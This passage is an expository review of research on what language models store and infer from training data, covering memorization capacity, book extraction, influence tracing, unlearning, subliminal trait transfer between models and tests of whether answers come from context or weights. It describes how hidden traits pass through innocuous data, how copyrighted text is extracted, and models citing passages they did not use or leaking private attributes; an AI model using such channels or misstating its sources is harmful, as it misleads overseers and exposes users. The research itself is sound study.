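If the reference model gives a line of the appendix a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁵, the trained model has memorized 25 bits of that line. A reference model that can do arithmetic would already give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ a high probability, so little of it would count as memorized.

To measure the maximum a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total stored in a model rose and then leveled off. This maximum grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.64 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision was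 not used for storage.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, with a method adapted from the earlier paper. Their models were much smaller, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, compared with 100,000 to 20 million in the earlier paper. Each training example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, and only the label, worth just under 7 bits, counted as stored information. They also trained with dropout, which switches off part of the network at random, and with strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Both discourage a network from fitting arbitrary details. Training ended after at most 5,000 passes through the data, or earlier if progress stalled, whereas Morris and colleagues ran a million training steps. It isn't clear how much each difference contributes, but capacity evidently depends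 on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

Even at the higher figure of 3.64 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold only about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Some models of this size learn from 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, more than 16,000 times what the model could hold. Morris and colleagues put the same number of tokens at about 7 terabytes on disk, which would be about 1,900 times the model's capacity. Text also compresses well, but if the 60 terabytes shrank to a tenth of their size, the corpus would still be over 1,600 times the model's capacity. At the lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, the model could hold less than 0.8 gigabytes.

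So uptake is false for the exact content of a large corpus, but the model may still learn most of the facts, because many of them are repeated. Thousands of documents may mention that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, and the model needs to store this only once. The sum is stronger evidence against uptake for details that appear in only one place and can't be predicted from other text, like the notary's hours.

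We can estimate how little room there is for such details. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its model OLMo 2 32B, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count about 3.2 billion documents in that data in *OLMoTrace*. The model has 32 billion parameters, far more than any model used to measure the figure of 3.64 bits per parameter. If that figure holds, the weights have room for about 37 bits per document. Picking out one day from the past century takes about 15 bits, so the model could store about two arbitrary dates from each document if it stored nothing else, including grammar.

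Experiments on real text are consistent with this. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web passages. The models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, they memorized less and began to predict new text better, perhaps because sharing information between passages saves space. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, and the researchers attribute all of those completions to generalization.

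Membership inference becomes harder in the same way. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its success from the ratio of model capacity to dataset size, then checked it on larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three datasets of different sizes, and the observed scores were about 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For any model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, it predicts 0.5, the same as guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model above has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. These predictions are for an average passage and for tests based on prediction error, so an unusual or often repeated passage might still be detectable. But for most entries in a large corpus, an investigator couldn't use this kind of test to find out whether the model had ever received them.

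### Whole books

Models memorize some texts far more completely than others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 books and 14 models whose weights are publicly available. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by file-sharing and that several developers used for training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book.

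The table covers two novels and three models trained on Books3. For each model, it gives the share of each novel that lies in passages the model has at least a 1% chance of reproducing word for word when given the text just before them.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

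Chance is not a plausible explanation for a probability of even 1%, because the passages are 50 tokens long and there are so many other ways to continue a text. As one control, Cooper and colleagues tested the Llama models on books published after the models' training had ended, and found only copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, likewise reproduced only widely copied passages from a book in the collection, such as verses from the King James Bible.

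The capacity estimates leave plenty of room for a few whole books. At 3.64 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 255 billion bits. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, and even uncompressed, at 8 bits per character, it would fill less than a hundred-thousandth of that space. A model can't store every book, but its capacity doesn't determine which ones it stores. Popularity probably matters, since other websites quote popular books at length and the same sentences appear many times in the training data. A record that a novel was in the training data is therefore compatible with the model having stored nearly all of the wording or almost none.

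Models that the public can't download also retain training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim text from copyrighted books in the output of commercial models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. How much a model reproduces also depends on its type. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in the blanks of a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. These models reproduced substantially less personal information from their training data than left-to-right models did.

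### Completing text that is not in the corpus

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed passages from the training corpus and trained again to test whether a model can produce a passage that a search of its corpus doesn't find.

One definition counts a passage as a member of the corpus if it shares at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with any document there. If n = 50, a 50-token passage counts only if a document contains all of it verbatim. If n = 5, any shared run of five tokens is enough, so far more passages count.

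The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted from the corpus every 50-token stretch that shared an n-gram with any of these passages.
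4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and gave it the same test.

When only exact copies had been deleted, the new model still completed up to about 40% of the passages, compared with about 1% under the strictest filter, n = 5. The results were similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The researchers found near-duplicates in the original corpus for every surviving passage they looked up, each differing slightly from the deleted text. One passage, from a genealogy site, contains questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its crest looks like. Another contains the same questions about the English Ragsdale family. A model that has seen the template with other surnames can fill in a new one. Under the strictest filter, most of the surviving passages were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

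In the second experiment, the researchers took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 altered copies of each text, none sharing an n-gram with the original, and trained existing models a little further on these copies. Some copies had random tokens in place of part of the text, and others had letters switched at random between capitals and lower case. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete a text exactly from copies in which half the tokens were random. Models trained on short, separate chunks of a text mostly failed to learn it.

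The altered copies contain the information, so the record is complete in the loose sense. But that doesn't help an investigator, who has to choose a rule for searching the corpus before knowing what form the information takes. Facts are harder to search for than wording, because a fact may appear in other words or another language, or be spread over several documents that no search would connect.

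These results also limit what we can conclude when a model recites something, since it may have completed the passage from a template. They don't undermine the findings about novels, because no template generates most of *1984*. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the models also reproduced nothing distinctive from books they hadn't seen.

### Tracing an output to its sources

An investigator can also start from something the model wrote and look for the training data behind it. One method is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the OLMo models' training data. It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the corpus and keeps those that are long and contain uncommon words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the user's prompt and the response. An alphabetical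 index of the corpus lets it process a typical response in about 4.5 seconds.

When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. A reader can open these pages and judge whether they are reliable. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. The model might have learned this fact from other pages with different wording.

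Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a competing method, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other programs share.

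Influence estimates address the question of cause more directly. They ask how the model's output would differ if one item had been missing from training. To answer exactly, a developer would have to train the model again for every item in the corpus, so researchers use an approximation. If z is a training item, z′ the output in question and L the model's prediction error, the influence of z on z′ is

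I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the error on z would change if we adjusted each weight slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A high score means, roughly, that adjusting the weights to predict the training item better would also make the output more likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, which it seldom does. A more basic problem is that the formula measures the influence of one item at a time. If a thousand pages state that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page could have almost no measured influence even though the model learned the fact from all of them together.

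In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether influence estimates find the sentences one would expect. They trained small models, one of them on English Wikipedia, and tested them on facts that link two names, such as Paris and France. For the Wikipedia model, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence on each correct answer. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This is partly because the method gives extra weight to very short texts. But a model may also learn from such sentences, since frequent mentions of a city make it a likelier answer to many kinds of questions. In that case, the model's correct answer may depend more on how often the corpus mentions the city than on anything it says about the relation.

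*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared keyword search with influence methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary keyword-ranking formula was better than the best influence method at retrieving text that supports a fact, although the influence method was good at finding text that affected the model's predictions. The two kinds of text overlapped more as models improved.

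*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve tracing methods on 35 models given additional training for particular tasks. Methods based on gradients ranked documents very differently from methods based on shared words. The word-based methods often picked documents that merely contained the same standard instructions, while the gradient-based methods tended to group examples that call for similar behavior. For example, the gradient-based methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the two share no subject.

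Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods address different questions. An investigator can search the training text to find out whether the model could have read that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. Explaining why the model said so requires evidence of what caused the answer, and the available estimates are rough. In both cases, the investigator must first establish that the answer came from the model's weights and not from the context.

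### Removing data and unlearning it

Deleting a document from the stored corpus does not change a model that has already learned from it. The developer can train a new model without the document or try machine unlearning, which alters the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the document. Researchers usually judge unlearning by how closely the altered model matches one retrained from scratch without the document.

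By that standard, even perfect unlearning may leave the knowledge in place. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues draw this conclusion from their retrained models, which had never received the deleted passages but still completed some of them. Anyone who wants to stop a model from producing a harmful text may therefore need to do more than make it forget the known copies.

A model can also learn facts from a corpus after sentences stating them have been removed. Sindlinger and colleagues tested their Wikipedia model on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. It knew 20.5% of them, or about 660. For each fact it knew, they deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it alone. A model trained on the remaining text scored only 3.2 percentage points lower.

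That small drop understates the effect. The new model got 261 of the original facts wrong, about 40% of those the first model knew, but made up much of the loss by answering other questions correctly. In some cases, the deletions had removed a competing answer. For instance, with Warsaw gone from much of the corpus, the model no longer ranked it above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Still, the new model got about 400 of the original facts right without the sentences most likely to teach them. The filter may have missed some nicknames and alternative spellings, and the researchers trained each model only once, so chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions.

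More thorough removal works better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two other retraining studies from 2026 in which deleting or anonymizing names did suppress the learning of facts. But thorough removal can also delete much of the training data. In the verbatim-completion study, the filter that left only 1% of the memorized passages deleted about 31% of the training tokens, whereas removing just the exact copies deleted about 0.05%. Removal should be most practical for something like the notary's hours, if only a few documents mention them. To remove the fact that Lisbon is Portugal's capital, a developer would have to delete much of what the corpus says about Lisbon and Portugal.

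## Facts and traits that models learn although no input states them

The deletion experiments suggest that a model can learn a fact from text that never states it. Models also draw inferences from their context, and these inferences are easier to study because researchers can see the whole context.

### Personal details in ordinary text

In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a Reddit user complains about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual maneuver. As with Portugal's capital, the model supplied the missing premise from its weights. The researchers tested nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles, after reading the profiles themselves and noting what they could tell about each writer's age, sex,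 income, location and four other attributes. At best, a model's first guess matched their labels about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right label about 95% of the time.

A check for memorization found only a few common quotations and web links, so the models must have inferred most of these details. They could still infer many of them after an anonymization tool had processed the comments, because clues such as regional slang remained. But the labels were the researchers' own judgments, so the scores measure how well the models agreed with careful readers, who could be wrong about a writer.

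Assistants can also reveal personal details in the messages they write. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants the stored memories of ten invented users. In each test, three of the memories pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The assistant had to answer a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking, and another model then guessed the attribute from only the message and the reply. If the assistant asks the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, the second model may well guess diabetes.

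When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reader's top three guesses still included it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases. These figures exclude the rate at which the reader guessed the attribute when the assistant had no sensitive memories, but they count a case if any of five replies gave the attribute away. A correct guess is weaker than knowledge, since people want refrigerators for many reasons, but a recipient can have reason to suspect diabetes even if no message mentions it.

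### Facts pieced together during training

A model can also draw a conclusion from its training data when none of the evidence is in its context, which is called out-of-context reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests the inductive form, in which a model has to combine many training examples to find a fact that none of them states. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, training the finished models further on a small, specialized dataset.

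In one task, the researchers replaced the names of five real cities with labels such as "City 50337" and trained models to predict the distances and directions between these and known cities. City 50337 was Paris, so one example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained random error, so a model couldn't pick a close neighbor or match a figure it had memorized. The researchers then asked which city it was, without giving the models any distances in the context or letting them write out their reasoning. Ten fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When the models had to choose a typical food of the city from a list that included foods from neighboring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

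Three accurate distances are generally enough to locate a point on the globe, so a handful of examples nearly implied the answer. The models had about 5,000 examples for each city and still named it only a little more than half the time. Their average error was 283 km for distant cities, but they did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because they had never had to produce such small numbers.

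Another task used biased coins, with one flip per training example. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked for the bias, but they had learned more than their answers showed. Those that had seen the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those that had seen the 70% coin. From this difference alone, the researchers could identify the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

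In one task, the researchers gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names and trained GPT-3.5 on examples that mostly showed the functions' inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 could then write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated formulas. It did worse in a version with no names, where each example came from one of two functions and nothing indicated that there were two. There it was poor at identifying the pair, though better than chance.

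The researchers also tried putting up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's context instead of fine-tuning it on them. It then essentially failed the city and coin tasks, and 200 examples helped little more than 10. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably reached their conclusions during training, rather than recalling examples and working out the answer when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both took, so later models may well be more reliable.

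### Recognizing a chatbot from its description

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation. They invented three chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots but no examples of their replies. They then put sample replies in the context, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

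GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more sample replies in German, but it also did so 49% of the time with no sample replies. It didn't recognize Albatross, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini recognized none of them.

The descriptions also affected how quickly GPT-4o learned from later training. Imran and colleagues trained it in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A version already trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% of words beginning with vowels after four rounds, while a version without that training took all seven. A fact in the training data can therefore make a model adopt a behavior faster, even if the model is poor at using that fact to answer questions.

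### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these experiments, a careful reader of the training data could have drawn the same conclusions. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

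1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

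The student often names cats more than it did before training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a version of the model Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on a million such lists.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on only if teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning that they shared their starting weights. A simplified calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when we adjust each weight slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

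s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the calculation offers no such assurance.

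*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tests how much the starting weights matter. It uses Pythia, a family of small research models. Some versions have the same starting weights but a different order of training data, while others have different starting weights but the same order. The table shows how often the student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and how much that probability typically rose in those cases.

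| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain in those cases (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights made the effect much stronger in these models but weren't necessary for it. They mattered less in a second family, OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for every other combination.

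Results for larger models from different developers are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model for cats, dogs or tigers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama model named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training on Qwen's lists and in a few percent of its answers afterward. That was far below the rate for Qwen itself, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

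Part of the signal may just be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So the data does contain a trace of the trait, even though no reader would connect the frequencies with cats.

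An investigator who tests for such a trait under the wrong instructions could also miss it. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instructions in the context. In the best case, the student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions present, but only 12.9% without them. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights instead of training a small add-on, a common shortcut called LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a Pythia model with all the weights adjusted, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

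### Whether the student has learned a fact

A preference for cats isn't true or false, so it can't be knowledge in the factive sense. A student that acquires this preference hasn't necessarily learned that its teacher loves cats, either. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also used teachers instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher named cats in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The students mostly picked up the topic, not the teacher's attitude toward it. The attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it but only 3% if the teacher hated it.

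Other things that pass on this way are closer to knowledge. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) improved a teacher's ability to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to spelling or counting letters. A student trained on those answers counted letters correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have strengthened something already in its weights.

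To test a function that the models couldn't already have learned, Dubiński and colleagues created a small neural network with random weights, which turned any four whole numbers into four others. They trained a teacher to predict its outputs, and trained a student on lists of words and ordinary answers that the teacher had written, with all digits removed. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line formula. The student therefore learned part of an arbitrary function from text that contained no description of it, though not enough to predict the outputs accurately.

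This only worked when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words or word pieces at each step. A student that received only the finished text learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions accounted for none of the variation. A record of the text alone would therefore omit the data from which the student learned the function. Even with a full record, we would also need the student's starting weights, because the same data can affect another model quite differently. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from a different family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

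### Facts that models learn in only one direction

Models also fail to draw conclusions that seem too obvious to count as inferences. If a model learns in training that Rui's manager is Marta, it may answer "Who is Rui's manager?" correctly but be unable to say whom Marta manages. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. It mainly affects facts stored in the weights, because a model with that fact in its context can usually answer both questions.

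A fair test needs a reversed question that the original fact answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence doesn't always produce one. "Every notary is a lawyer" doesn't imply that every lawyer is a notary, so a model that doesn't reverse it hasn't made a mistake.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) studies models trained on artificial sets of facts and attributes their failures on reversed questions mainly to word order. It rules out the explanation that these models don't understand that "manages" is the reverse of "has as a manager". When the training data included facts in both orders, the models answered forward and reversed questions almost equally well. This is harder to test in a large commercial model, because its training text may already contain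 a well-known fact in both orders.

The models in *Connecting the Dots* could infer a function's input from its output, although they had trained only in the other direction. The paper suggests that they already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas nothing in a model's earlier training helps it get from Marta to Rui.

### Two-step questions without written reasoning

The office agent had both memos in its context when it worked out where the meeting was. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two facts that they learned separately in training. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included a question that requires both facts, such as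 where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to answer this type of question. The researchers then asked the models the same type of question about the other 243 pairs.

The models knew the individual facts and mostly answered well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. This may be because a model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers and has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues forced one version of Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order, but it still failed.

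The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language.

A model can fail to combine two facts even when both are in its context. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt gave three people's birth years, matched each of them with another person born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3% they would have got by guessing. The best reached about 50%, but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

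Leading commercial models are now much better at combining facts from their original training. On a set of questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, GPT-4 got 9.7% right without written reasoning. The later Gemini 3 Pro got 60% when a list of the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and 46% without the list. The list contains no information about Tesla or the elements, but it gives the model more computation before it has to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that need four or five steps. Researchers are also trying to remove the limit for newly taught facts, as in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), so the failures from 2024 may be weak evidence about current models.

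An investigator would have misjudged the models in these experiments by assuming that they knew only what their training data stated, or that they knew everything it implied. A model learned that City 50337 is Paris, though no training example said so. GPT-4o couldn't say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the intermediate step, even though its data implied the answer. Neither assumption would have predicted that Qwen would come to favor cats after training on lists of numbers, since no statement about cats follows from them.

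## Telling whether an answer came from the context or from the weights

Suppose a user asks the office agent where the parties signed the contract, and it answers "Lisbon". The agent could have gotten the answer from Memo 1, which names the city. But if the parties are large companies, newspapers may have reported the signing before the model's training ended, and the agent could have answered correctly without the memo. The log looks the same either way. The difference matters if the memo was confidential, or if an investigator wants to treat the answer as evidence that the agent took in the memo. It also matters to anyone who hopes to trace the answer to training text, since that makes sense only if the weights supplied it.

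Many systems search for relevant passages, put them in the context and have the model cite them. These citations don't show whether an answer came from the context, because a model that answers from its weights can still cite a passage that happens to agree. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it.

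Researchers test where an answer came from by changing the context and checking whether the answer changes. They can replace a fact with a false one, hide names the model might recognize, or delete part of the text.

### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, plant false facts in the context, a procedure they call counterfactual value substitution.

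1. The model answers a question using five passages from a search and cites some of them.
2. A program looks for a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips numbers that are also in the question, because the model could simply copy those.
3. The program replaces the number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles. By default, it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
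4. The model answers the same question again, using the edited passages.
5. If the new answer contains the false number, the program counts the claim as coming from the context. If it contains the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory, meaning the weights. The program discards most answers that contain both numbers or neither.

In one case, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. A Qwen model still gave the correct date, 1037, but cited two of the edited passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model gave an absurd release date, June 29, 1967, which did come from the context.

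The table shows the share of claims that six models answered from memory. Each figure in the middle column is based on 417 to 498 claims.

| Model | Year moved by 2–5 | Year moved by 18–40 | Year moved by 120–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Not tested | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Not tested | 6.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Not tested | 8.3% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
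| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | 15.7% | Not tested |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, presumably because they have memorized more. Other factors matter too, since the Llama model relied on memory almost twice as often as a Qwen model of similar size.

The rates also rise with the distance between the false year and the true one. It is reasonable for a model to reject a passage that says the Seljuk Empire was founded in 1866, and the model may well have processed the passage before rejecting it. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence rather than where an answer came from. They think the smallest changes come closest to showing the source, because a model has little reason to reject a year that is only slightly wrong.

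In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value but also gave the true one and disputed the source. The researchers counted these claims as coming from the context, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither "context" nor "weights" describes these answers well, because they show that the model processed the passage and also had the fact in its weights.

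An earlier version of the procedure roughly doubled some of the rates, because the program edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. People discovered the mistake when they labelled 97 cases without seeing the program's labels. They disagreed with the program on 18, and the titles explained 15 of those. Correcting the mistake lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. An investigator who changed "Lisbon" in Memo 1 would also have to look for the city in file names, subject lines and calendar entries.

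Some answers depend on both the context and the weights. If the context says that a meeting is in Lisbon, the agent may conclude that it is in Portugal's capital. If the investigator then changes "Lisbon" to "Oslo" throughout the context, the agent may conclude that the meeting is in Norway's capital. Attributing that answer to the context alone would overlook the fact that Oslo is Norway's capital, which came from the weights.

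### What a model knew and what it used

Planting a false fact means generating a second answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues also looked for methods that needed less computation to spot claims from memory. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

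The usual way to check a citation is with an entailment model, a program that tests whether a passage supports a claim. This method averaged 0.51 and did not reliably beat guessing on any of the six models. The researchers attribute this to a model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with what it has written, so the check finds nothing wrong. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, when the passages are correct, but it fits this test less well because the passages had been edited to contradict the claims from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed value, so comparing the numbers could have caught them. The entailment models apparently failed to detect the mismatched numbers, which is a separate weakness from the one the researchers describe.

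The best methods, which averaged 0.79, run the model over its answer twice, with and without the passages in the context, and compare its probabilities at the exact position of the disputed value. If the model already gives "1037" a high probability without the passages, adding them changes little, which suggests that the claim came from memory. Probabilities measured only with the passages present did not help. In practice, nobody would know in advance which part of an answer to examine. When the researchers checked every number in an answer, one model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

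Even a perfect measurement of this kind would show only what the model knew beforehand, and models often know a fact but follow a document that contradicts it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the disputed value without any passages for 220 of its claims. After the edit, it repeated the value from memory in only 29 of these cases and followed the passages in the other 191. At best, 45% of the claims the method flagged had come from memory.

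### Hiding the names

When an agent ranks a hundred items, there is no single value to change. In *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026), the analyst instead replaces each item's name with a code such as "Gene_088", using the same code wherever the name appears, and shuffles the rows. One session of the model gets the coded data, and a separate session gets the same data with the real names. The analyst then translates the codes back and compares the two results.

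Cuccarese developed the method while using Anthropic's Claude to look for cancer drug targets. In one test, Claude received a table of figures on 100 genes in colorectal cancer and had to choose the 20 best targets from those figures alone. When it could see the gene names, Claude ranked KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors". The table contained nothing about such drugs, so Claude must have known about them from training. When KRAS was labeled only as Gene_088, Claude ranked it fifth.

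Across four types of cancer, hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20, or about three genes. Both versions of each list included the same number of targets with approved drugs. The names made more difference when the figures didn't clearly favor some genes over others, as in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. There, the well-known gene PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd when Claude could see its name.

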